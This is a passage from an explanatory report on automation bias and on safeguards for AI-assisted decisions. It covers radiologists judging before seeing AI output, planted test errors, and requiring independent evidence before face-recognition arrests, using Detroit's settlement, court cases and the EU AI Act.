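The first read did not take longer overall, which surprised the researchers, but individual radiologists' speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of lung nodules on CT scans. Showing the AI's output after a first read added about 78 seconds per case compared with reading without AI, and showing it from the start saved about 11 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the second estimate was compatible with anything from about eight minutes saved to eight minutes lost.

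Showing the AI's output from the start also doesn't reliably save time. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), AI cut the average reading time for brain scans from 179 to 136 seconds. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), AI lengthened the median time from 107 to 122 seconds for a junior radiologist and from 89 to 103 seconds for a senior one.

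In the first of these aneurysm studies, inexperienced readers also found 100% of the aneurysms with AI, compared with 69% without it. If they had to read each scan before seeing the AI's marks, they would still get that help unless they then stuck to their first answer.

### When the operator and the AI disagree

The veterinary radiologists revised only about 5% of their first diagnoses that disagreed with the AI's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding an AI's output until an accountant has recorded an estimate, but calls it an open question whether this reduces harmful reliance or entrenches a wrong first estimate.

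Other people who judged first have deferred to AI much more readily. In the timed face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants abandoned roughly 40% of their correct initial answers when the system was wrong. The pathologists tested by Rosbach and colleagues made their own estimates first but gave the AI's almost equal weight.

An institution can have someone other than the first operator settle disagreements with the AI. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger, Analytis and colleagues studied a rule under which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers tested the rule by recombining more than 41,000 existing decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, rather than by running a new trial. On average, the rule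 was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

But when the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. People who had the right answer kept it despite wrong advice 80% of the time, whereas the tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, even when they judge independently.

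The rule did better than advice overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, and in those the rule did 10.4 points better. That is a gain of 0.77 × 10.4 = 8.0 points, against a loss of 0.23 × 11.9 = 2.7 points from the cases where the AI was wrong. The advantage disappears if accepting a wrong output is more than about three times as bad as refusing a right one. For arrests, it would be safer to let the first operator's "no" stop the process, without a tie-breaker. That makes *s* zero and leaves *q* equal to *a*, but loses every right match the operator wrongly rejects.

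Some breast screening already relies partly on radiologists judging first. In the German PRAIM study, the AI showed an alert only after a radiologist had judged an examination to be normal. Radiologists still accepted some of the alerts, so doctors sometimes change an answer they have already committed to.

### Hiding the answer from forensic examiners

A detective can't search millions of faces before the software does, but a forensic procedure called sequential unmasking still works here. An examiner studies the unknown item, such as a fingerprint from a crime scene, and records its features before seeing the suspect's sample. Before seeing the candidate list in a face search, the examiner would write down what the probe image shows, including any scars or marks, and which parts of the face are too blurred to use.

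Recording the features first stops the examiner from choosing them because they match. Jennifer Coulson justified selecting Robert Williams by his facial hair and the thickness of his lips. An examiner who has already written that the picture is too dark to show the lips clearly can't later cite them as a reason for a match. But the software still selects lookalikes, and an innocent man may share every feature on the list.

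Examiners also need protection from other information about the case. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2006 study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. They recommend an expanded form of sequential unmasking, in which examiners never see irrelevant information, such as a candidate's criminal record, and see relevant but potentially biasing information only later. Examiners document any change of mind.

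Some fingerprint examiners want to remove the scores from search results and shuffle the candidates, since a print's place on the list can sway experts. Stewart and Kukucka suggest doing the same with faces, or revealing the scores only after the examiner has recorded a decision. They also want a second examiner to check each match without knowing what the first one decided.

Removing the scores may change less than shuffling the list. In their experiment, random scores affected how similar the faces looked to people but not which face they picked. The researchers did not test whether any of these safeguards prevents wrong matches. Shuffling also discards useful information, because good software usually puts the right person at the top if he is in the gallery. Losing that order hardly matters with three candidates, but with 50 it could add hours of work. Showing examiners the original order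 after they record a decision would restore the information, but they would already have spent the extra time.

### Practice on the system's mistakes

Operators who have seen a system fail have a reason to check it. Dratsch's radiologists, by contrast, received ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though not always completely. Telling people that an aid can fail may help less than letting them see it fail. Students whom Skitka taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but still missed as many events that the aid failed to announce.

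The effect of a training course may fade after months of correct outputs. Airports deal with a similar problem by planting test errors in daily work. Their X-ray machines can insert a picture of a gun or bomb into the scan of a real bag and notify the screener afterwards that it was a test. Screeners get regular practice, and the airport learns how many test weapons each one catches.

Planted errors should also make operators more alert. When 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the operator with a *d′* of 2 who tries to make as few errors as possible catches only one of them. If a supervisor adds 40 planted errors, about 5% of outputs are wrong. By the same formula, if the operator treats planted and real errors as equally serious, they should catch 31% of the wrong outputs, including three of the ten real errors. They should also reject about six correct outputs, up from fewer than one.

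For face searches, Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as someone who had died before it. An examiner who picks one has certainly made a mistake. If an examiner picked a planted face in 10 of 50 tests, the error rate on such faces would be about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 33%. A police force would need many more tests to compare individual examiners. The planted faces would also need to look as much like the culprit as the wrong faces the software actually returns, or the tests would make examiners look better than they are.

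Tests that plant errors need a reliable way to remove each error before anyone acts on it. An airport screener can learn within seconds that an error was planted. A false target in a live military system is far more dangerous, so armed forces should plant errors in exercises instead.

### Where operators can afford it

Delays add up when operators handle many cases. PRAIM's radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination that the AI had tagged as normal, so adding a 30-second wait would almost triple that time. A prompt that appears on every case soon becomes routine. *Who Does What?* (2026), on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work that found such forcing can make automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. A hospital that bought the software to save time will be tempted to switch the prompts off.

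Breast screening programmes can have radiologists judge first more easily than they can slow them down, because in many programmes two radiologists already read each mammogram. One or both can read it without the AI, as in ScreenTrustCAD, at little extra cost. Programmes that use AI to replace the second reader, as MASAI did for most women, would give up some of their savings. Reading first also helps radiologists legally, since mock jurors were more lenient towards one who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result. But with a suspected blood clot in the lungs, the AI helps partly by moving the scan to the front of the queue, and holding back its finding could delay treatment.

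Police can usually use both remedies. Few face searches are too urgent for an examiner to spend half an hour on the probe image first, and preventing wrongful arrests justifies losing some correct leads. When someone's life is in immediate danger, police may have to act on a lead sooner, but they can still record that nobody has checked it independently.

In planned strikes, an analyst could describe a building from recent images before seeing its label in the targeting database. In Minab, this might have revealed the wall between the school and the naval base. The extra step would require more analysts or fewer targets per day, and commanders who want speed may accept neither. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide doesn't have time for this, so it has to practice with false alarms before the war.

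## Requiring evidence the AI did not produce

A careful examiner who judges first and knows how uncertain the system is can still accept a lookalike, because the two faces are alike. Another remedy is to require a different kind of evidence before anyone acts, such as phone records or a fingerprint, so that a detective doesn't need to be good at comparing faces.

### What makes evidence independent

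Evidence is independent of an AI identification if the cause of a wrong identification does not also make the evidence point to the same wrong person. If *E* is the new evidence, this means that

P(*E* | innocent and matched) = P(*E* | innocent)

In other words, the evidence is no more likely to incriminate an innocent person whom the software picked than any other innocent person.

A second officer's comparison of the same two photographs does not meet this requirement, because the resemblance that misled the software can mislead the officer too. A second algorithm isn't influenced by the first one's result, but if it runs on the same image, it lacks the same details, and both may give a high score to an innocent man who looks like the culprit. Agreement between the two therefore adds little, though disagreement gives the detective a reason to doubt the lead.

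Although a witness has their own memory of the crime, their choice of the matched face from a lineup isn't independent evidence, because the software selected the suspect for looking like the culprit.

Phone location data pass the test. They can be wrong, since people lend their phones or leave them at home and one mast may cover many streets, but the owner's resemblance to the thief doesn't make these errors more likely.

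An alibi record, such as a card payment or a shift log, is also independent evidence. A good alibi can clear a suspect, but the lack of one proves little, because many innocent people can't show where they were at a given time.

Evidence can be independent of the AI even if police would never have found it without the AI. If an AI match leads police to a man whose fingerprints are on the stolen cash box, the fingerprints are as strong as they would be if an anonymous tip had led police to him. But they can justify arresting him only if police find them first.

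### How much each kind of evidence adds

In the earlier example of searches with grainy images, an officer accepted 225 right hits and 300 wrong ones, so an accepted hit was right about 43% of the time. The odds were 225/300, or 0.75. New evidence multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio:

| New evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the match is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43% |
| A witness picks the suspect from a tainted lineup | 1.5 | 53% |
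| Location evidence places the suspect at the scene | 80 | 98% |
| Police look for location evidence and find none | 0.2 | 13% |

The ratios are invented, but they follow from plausible differences between the kinds of evidence. Suppose witnesses pick the culprit from 45% of lineups and an innocent lookalike from 30%. The likelihood ratio is 0.45/0.30 = 1.5, and a pick raises the odds to 1.125, or a 53% chance. If an innocent suspect bore no special resemblance to the culprit, witnesses might pick him only 5% of the time. The ratio would then be 9, and a pick would raise the chance to 87%.

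Suppose police find location evidence for 80% of culprits and 1% of innocent lookalikes. They find it for 180 of the 225 culprits and 3 of the 300 innocent people, so 180 of the 183 suspects with this evidence are guilty. They find none for the other 45 culprits and 297 innocent people, so only 45 of those 342 suspects are guilty.

The 1% figure for innocent lookalikes who were near the shop is reasonable if the lookalike lives in another state. It is too low if police search local mugshots for someone who robbed a shop on a busy street. If 20% of innocent lookalikes were near the shop that day, the ratio would be only 4, and finding location evidence would raise the chance that the match is correct to 75%. Location evidence is therefore most useful with huge galleries such as Clearview AI's, whose lookalikes can live anywhere.

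Police have to count the searches that find nothing, such as the licence plate search the ACLU of Florida describes in Robert Dillon's case. A detective who reports only successful checks can make a weak case look strong. If each of ten independent checks has a 10% chance of matching an innocent person, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### Detroit's rule

Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams is unusually clear in requiring independent evidence. Under the police directive attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024), an arrest after a face search "must be supported by additional independent reliable evidence". A lead from the search combined with a lineup identification does not meet this standard.

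The department had first tried adding reviewers. After Williams's arrest, it created a policy with "three independent sign offs", it told Michigan Public in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Three people reviewing the same match are still judging the same resemblance. After Porcha Woodruff's arrest became public in 2023, the police chief said there must be evidence outside the technology that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity to commit the crime", according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

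The settlement also restricts photo lineups. Before holding one, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence other than the face match connects the suspect to the crime. Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view the lineup, which would have excluded the security guard who picked out Williams. The officer running the lineup must not know which person is the suspect and must show the photographs one at a time. Nobody may tell the witness about the face search.

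Another provision bans images "derived from facial recognition" from the lineup. This would achieve little on its own, because a different photograph of the same man shows the same face. The requirement for prior evidence matters more, because it keeps a man out of the lineup if resemblance is the only reason to suspect him.

The rule still has a weakness in how it treats witnesses. It gives "eyewitness testimony" as an example of other evidence, and the form for recording that evidence has a box for "witness statements". A detective could tick that box for an independent witness, such as a neighbour who saw the suspect run from the house, but also for someone who became sure of the suspect's face only after a detective showed it to them.

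### State laws and the EU AI Act

Most legal rules require less. A 2020 Washington State law bars police from using a face match as the "sole basis" for probable cause, the level of suspicion US police need for an arrest, but lets them combine it with other evidence. That evidence doesn't have to be independent of the match, so a lineup tainted by the match could satisfy the law's wording.

Virginia's 2022 law barred police from using a facial recognition match in an affidavit to establish probable cause, so they needed other evidence to put before the judge. But if that evidence was a witness's choice from a lineup, leaving out the match could also hide the reason to distrust that choice.

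Maryland's 2024 law comes closer to Detroit's rule by calling for "additional, independently obtained evidence" to establish probable cause or a positive identification. However, evidence can be independently obtained and still depend on the AI's match, for example if a second detective runs the lineup. The ACLU of Maryland urged the state police to say in their model policy that a lineup is not enough, because false matches often look so much like the culprit that they taint the lineup.

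A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, ID Tech reported in November 2026.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires more people to check an AI identification, but does not require evidence from another source. It covers systems that identify people remotely, such as those that search a database for a face from a security camera. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong identification can lead to arrest or deportation.

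If authorities interpret "separately" strictly, it could prevent the second person from copying the first, but both may look at the same pictures. In the grainy-image example, adding a second officer raised the chance that an accepted match was right from 43% to at most 57%, compared with 98% with location evidence. Article 26(10) of the Act also prohibits police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of a system used to search recorded images. Like Washington's law, it does not specify what the additional evidence must be.

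Neither duty applies yet. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for this class of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027.

### Osorio v. Kilmer

American courts are also working out how much evidence the Constitution requires. In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent check. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. He is suing the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

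According to ID Tech, Osorio's complaint alleges that Kilmer relied solely on a face match and "failed to completely and adequately investigate or verify the identity" of the suspect. It also says that department policy treats a match only as a lead, not as proof of identity. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Under the doctrine of qualified immunity, officials owe damages only if they violated such law.

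In early November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky let the suit proceed. He ruled that an uncorroborated AI conclusion can't justify an arrest, and he denied Kilmer immunity at this stage. ID Tech reports that the judge saw "good reason" to believe Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained why he suspected Osorio.

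The decision came early in the case. When a defendant asks for dismissal, the judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so nobody has yet established what Kilmer did or knew. Kilmer can raise immunity again once both sides have gathered evidence. The ruling also does not bind other courts, though their judges may find it persuasive.

A federal judge dismissed Porcha Woodruff's suit against a Detroit officer on August 5, 2025, because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). The carjacking victim had picked Woodruff from a photo lineup, and the judge said the officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled her out as an accomplice. Her lawyer said he planned to appeal. The judge also wrote in the decision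 that face searches "may be fundamentally unreliable", according to an ACLU brief in another case.

Both rulings could be legally correct. Osorio alleges that the detective had only the match, whereas the officer in Woodruff's case had a match and a witness. Probable cause also requires only what courts call a fair probability of guilt, which can be below 50%. An arrest on the 53% chance in the example might therefore be lawful, even though about 47 of every 100 people arrested on such odds would be innocent. Biometric Update notes that US police are liable for a false arrest only if they lacked probable cause, so people whom a witness also picked may have little chance of compensation. Detroit's rule protects them better than the constitution does as the judge applied it in Woodruff's case.

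### The Tolbert case

A murder case in Ohio concerns a home search rather than an arrest. Someone shot and killed Blake Story in Cleveland in February 2024. Police watching street cameras later noticed a man they thought looked like the gunman and obtained video of his face from a convenience store he had entered. Detective Michael Legg testified that the man had the same "build, hair style, clothing and walking characteristics" as the gunman, according to court reporting quoted in Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*. The Record reports that police recorded this footage six days after the killing.

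A regional fusion center, which shares intelligence between police agencies, ran the man's face through Clearview AI. The search returned several people, including Qeyeon Tolbert. According to the ACLU's brief, which supports Tolbert, Legg wrote in the affidavit for a warrant to search Tolbert's home that police had "received an identification" from the fusion center, and did not mention face recognition. Every page of the Clearview results carried a warning that they were only leads and that police had to verify them. When police searched the home, they found a gun and other evidence.

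The case against Tolbert depends on two identifications. The officers' impression connects the gunman to the man in the shop, and the face match connects the man in the shop to Tolbert. If the first has a 60% chance of being right and the second 90%, the chance that both are right is 54%. Even a perfect face match would raise this only to 60%. Because more evidence that Tolbert was the man in the shop would not be enough, police needed evidence that connected him to the shooting.

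On January 9, 2025, the trial judge excluded the evidence from the search. The prosecution appealed, and in September the Ohio Court of Appeals reversed the order and sent the case back (*State v. Tolbert*, 2025). According to *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant*, the appeals court held that the trial judge had misapplied *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision about misleading affidavits.

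That decision sets out two steps:

1. The defendant must show that police put a false statement in the affidavit deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. Many courts apply the same test to important omissions.
2. The court removes the false statement, adds any omitted facts and asks whether what remains establishes probable cause.

In the second step, the judge sets aside the supposed identification and looks at the remaining evidence, which is similar to a test for independent evidence. In the first appeal in *State v. Tolbert*, Kessler, Thaxter and colleagues argued on behalf of groups supporting the defence that the remaining evidence could not justify searching one particular apartment in a building with several. *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant* says that the appeals court did not find that Legg had intentionally misled the judge, and that it believed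 there was enough evidence without the match.

After the case went back, the trial court excluded the evidence again, and the prosecution appealed a second time. According to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026), that appeal was still pending in June 2026, and the decision was expected to test whether police must tell judges when an algorithm helped establish probable cause.

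### When a match outweighs a birth certificate

US immigration agents reportedly follow nearly the opposite of Detroit's rule. In October 2025, the news outlet 404 Media reported on Mobile Fortify, a phone app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use to scan people's faces. Representative Bennie Thompson told the outlet that ICE officials had called an apparent match a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. He also said an agent could ignore evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicated the person was not a citizen.

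This is a Democratic politician's account of what officials said, so it may not describe what agents usually do. If it is accurate, agents may disregard the kind of evidence that could reveal a false match. A birth certificate can be forged or belong to someone else, but its holder's resemblance to a person in a government database doesn't make either more likely. An agent who doubted the certificate could check it with the office that issued it. An officer in Reno made the same mistake in Jason Killinger's arrest, trusting a casino's match over a driver's licence.

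### Why "lead only" policies fail

Police in several of the known wrongful arrests already had rules against relying on a match alone. Jacksonville Beach had one, and so did Florence, according to Osorio's complaint. The officer in Killinger's case testified that Reno required corroboration. The detective in Tolbert's case received pages that included the Clearview warnings.

One reason, as in Jacksonville Beach, is that such rules may not specify what other evidence officers need. Detroit's rule avoids this problem by naming the combination of evidence that isn't enough. Another is that officers who break such a rule may face no consequences, especially if nobody outside the department learns of the search.

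Judges can refuse a weak warrant only if they know what evidence it is based on. In Randal Quran Reid's case, the Louisiana affidavits cited "a credible source" and never mentioned face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. The same judge signed warrants against two other people for the same theft, again based on "a credible source", and the sheriff's office later recalled those too.

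Detroit now attaches a report on the search to every warrant request for a person identified through it. The report must include the probe image before and after any editing, and list problems such as low light or a partly covered face. It must also give the date of the matching photograph and the number of other photographs of the person in the gallery. With that number, a judge or defence lawyer can ask why, for example, only one of a man's five photographs came up. The report would be even more useful if it had to include the checks that pointed away from the suspect.

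Defendants need this information too. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* warns that the case the defence sees may rest on evidence police found later, such as stolen property or a confession, while the AI identification that led to it stays hidden. Stolen property can be strong independent evidence of guilt, but a lawyer who doesn't know about the match can't challenge the search that found it or ask whether the software returned other candidates.

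Audits can find violations that no defendant has noticed. The settlement required Detroit to review every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which police made an arrest or obtained a warrant after a face search produced a lead. For each case, auditors had to record whether police used a lineup and what independent evidence they had. If police had no independent evidence, the department had to notify the prosecutor. The audits can help people who pleaded guilty, whose cases rarely become known. Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, told ABC News that people charged on a face match and a lineup "often face significant pressure to plead guilty".

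Auditors need the log of searches, which Detroit's directive requires the department to keep for at least one year. Some wrongful arrests come to light only years later, when a log kept for the minimum time would be gone.

Excluding evidence, as the trial judge did in Tolbert's case, gives police and prosecutors a strong reason to be open with judges. But it does little for innocent people like Angela Lipps and Robert Dillon, who had no incriminating evidence in their homes for a court to exclude. Their remedy is a lawsuit, which comes after the arrest and may fail if the officer had a witness who picked them out of a lineup.

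Under Detroit's settlement, breaking the face recognition rules counts as major misconduct, for which the stated remedy is dismissal. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the department may not propose weakening the protections before then. Two commanders must also approve each arrest, so a detective can break the rules unnoticed only if the commanders are also careless.

### Second readers and second sources

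Hospitals already require independent evidence before they treat most suspected breast cancers. When radiologists recall a woman, she has further scans, and doctors normally take a tissue sample before they operate. If both the software and the radiologist mistook a harmless shadow for a tumour, the sample won't look like cancer under a microscope. Hospitals treat the recall as a lead, much as Detroit police treat a face match.

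This protects women from false alarms but not from missed cancers, since nobody takes a tissue sample from a woman with a normal-looking mammogram. To catch missed cancers, screening programmes depend on a second reader. If that reader doesn't see the AI's result, its failure to mark a tumour can't influence them. In the earlier invented example, radiologists who read alone found six of the ten cancers that the software missed, while those who read with AI found three.

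Both readers missed the other four cancers because they had the same image. Blind double reading therefore provides a second look but not fully independent evidence. It is still worth doing because a tissue sample or an extra scan for every woman would be far too burdensome.

Armed forces can require a second source before they strike, but where each source gets its information matters more than the number of sources. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 people as targets and is wrong about 100 of them, the error rate officers reported for Lavender. If the second source uses the same phone data, it might confirm 90% of the correct targets and 80% of the wrong ones. The list would then have 810 correct targets and 80 wrong ones, making it only 91% accurate. If an independent source confirmed 90% of the correct targets and 5% of the wrong ones, the list would have 810 correct targets and 5 wrong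 ones, making it more than 99% accurate.

In Minab, the targeting records reportedly still listed the school as a military building. A recent satellite image or the school's website would have been an independent source. Two copies of the same outdated record could have satisfied a rule that required two sources but did not require them to be independent.

Independent evidence can also be weak. The Patriot crew's electronic challenge to the British Tornado did not depend on the radar's classification of the aircraft, but a missile and a friendly aircraft with faulty equipment would both have failed to answer it.

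### What the rule costs

If police must have independent evidence, they will sometimes fail to arrest a guilty person whom the software correctly identified. In the example with grainy images, police who arrested everyone whose match an officer had accepted would arrest 225 culprits and 300 innocent people. If they also required location evidence, they would arrest 180 culprits and 3 innocent people. The requirement would prevent the arrest of 297 innocent people and 45 culprits, or between six and seven innocent people for each culprit.

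Requiring location evidence has a less favourable trade-off when the pictures are better. In the earlier example, 1,000 searches with good images produced 450 right hits and 165 wrong ones. If an officer accepts 90% of the right hits and 25% of the wrong ones, 405 culprits and about 41 innocent people remain. The requirement would then prevent 81 correct arrests and spare about 41 innocent people. Someone who thinks a wrongful arrest is at least twice as bad as a missed one would still want the rule, but someone who weighs them equally would not.

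These figures are based on the assumptions that location is the only evidence that counts and that every lost arrest is permanent. In practice, a detective who can't place the suspect at the scene can look for fingerprints, stolen goods or messages, or wait for another lead. Some culprits would still escape, particularly those who left their phone at home and stole something untraceable.

There is little direct evidence of how many cases police give up because of the rule. Of the 23 departments whose records The Washington Post could assess, eight shared records that showed no arrests without independent evidence. This suggests that police can work this way, but it doesn't show how many cases those departments gave up. Detroit must report each year how many investigations the technology assisted, so researchers could compare the years before and after the 2024 rules. They would have to allow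 for changes in crime and in how often police ran searches.

How long the rule delays an arrest depends on the evidence. Checking where a suspect lives takes minutes, and a phone call may produce an alibi, but DNA results can take weeks. Most of the known wrongful arrests were for theft, fraud or other crimes that police had already been investigating for some time, so a few more days would have done little harm. But in a kidnapping, police may need to act on a match before they can confirm it.

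Police sometimes need a warrant to get the independent evidence. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that they generally need one to get records of where a person's phone has been. If a match can't establish probable cause, a judge may refuse the warrant for the records that would confirm the match or clear the suspect. Tolbert's case raises the same difficulty, because the prosecution wants to use a gun that police found only by searching the home.

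Police can often start with evidence that needs no warrant. They can ask suspects where they were, look at public posts, call an employer or invite suspects to share their own phone records. Detroit's rule also leaves some room to gather evidence, because it requires independent evidence for arrests and arrest warrants but not for searches. A legislature could also let a judge approve a narrow request, such as one day of location data, on weaker evidence than an arrest requires, provided that the judge knows about the match. This would intrude on some innocent people's privacy, but far less than a night in jail would.
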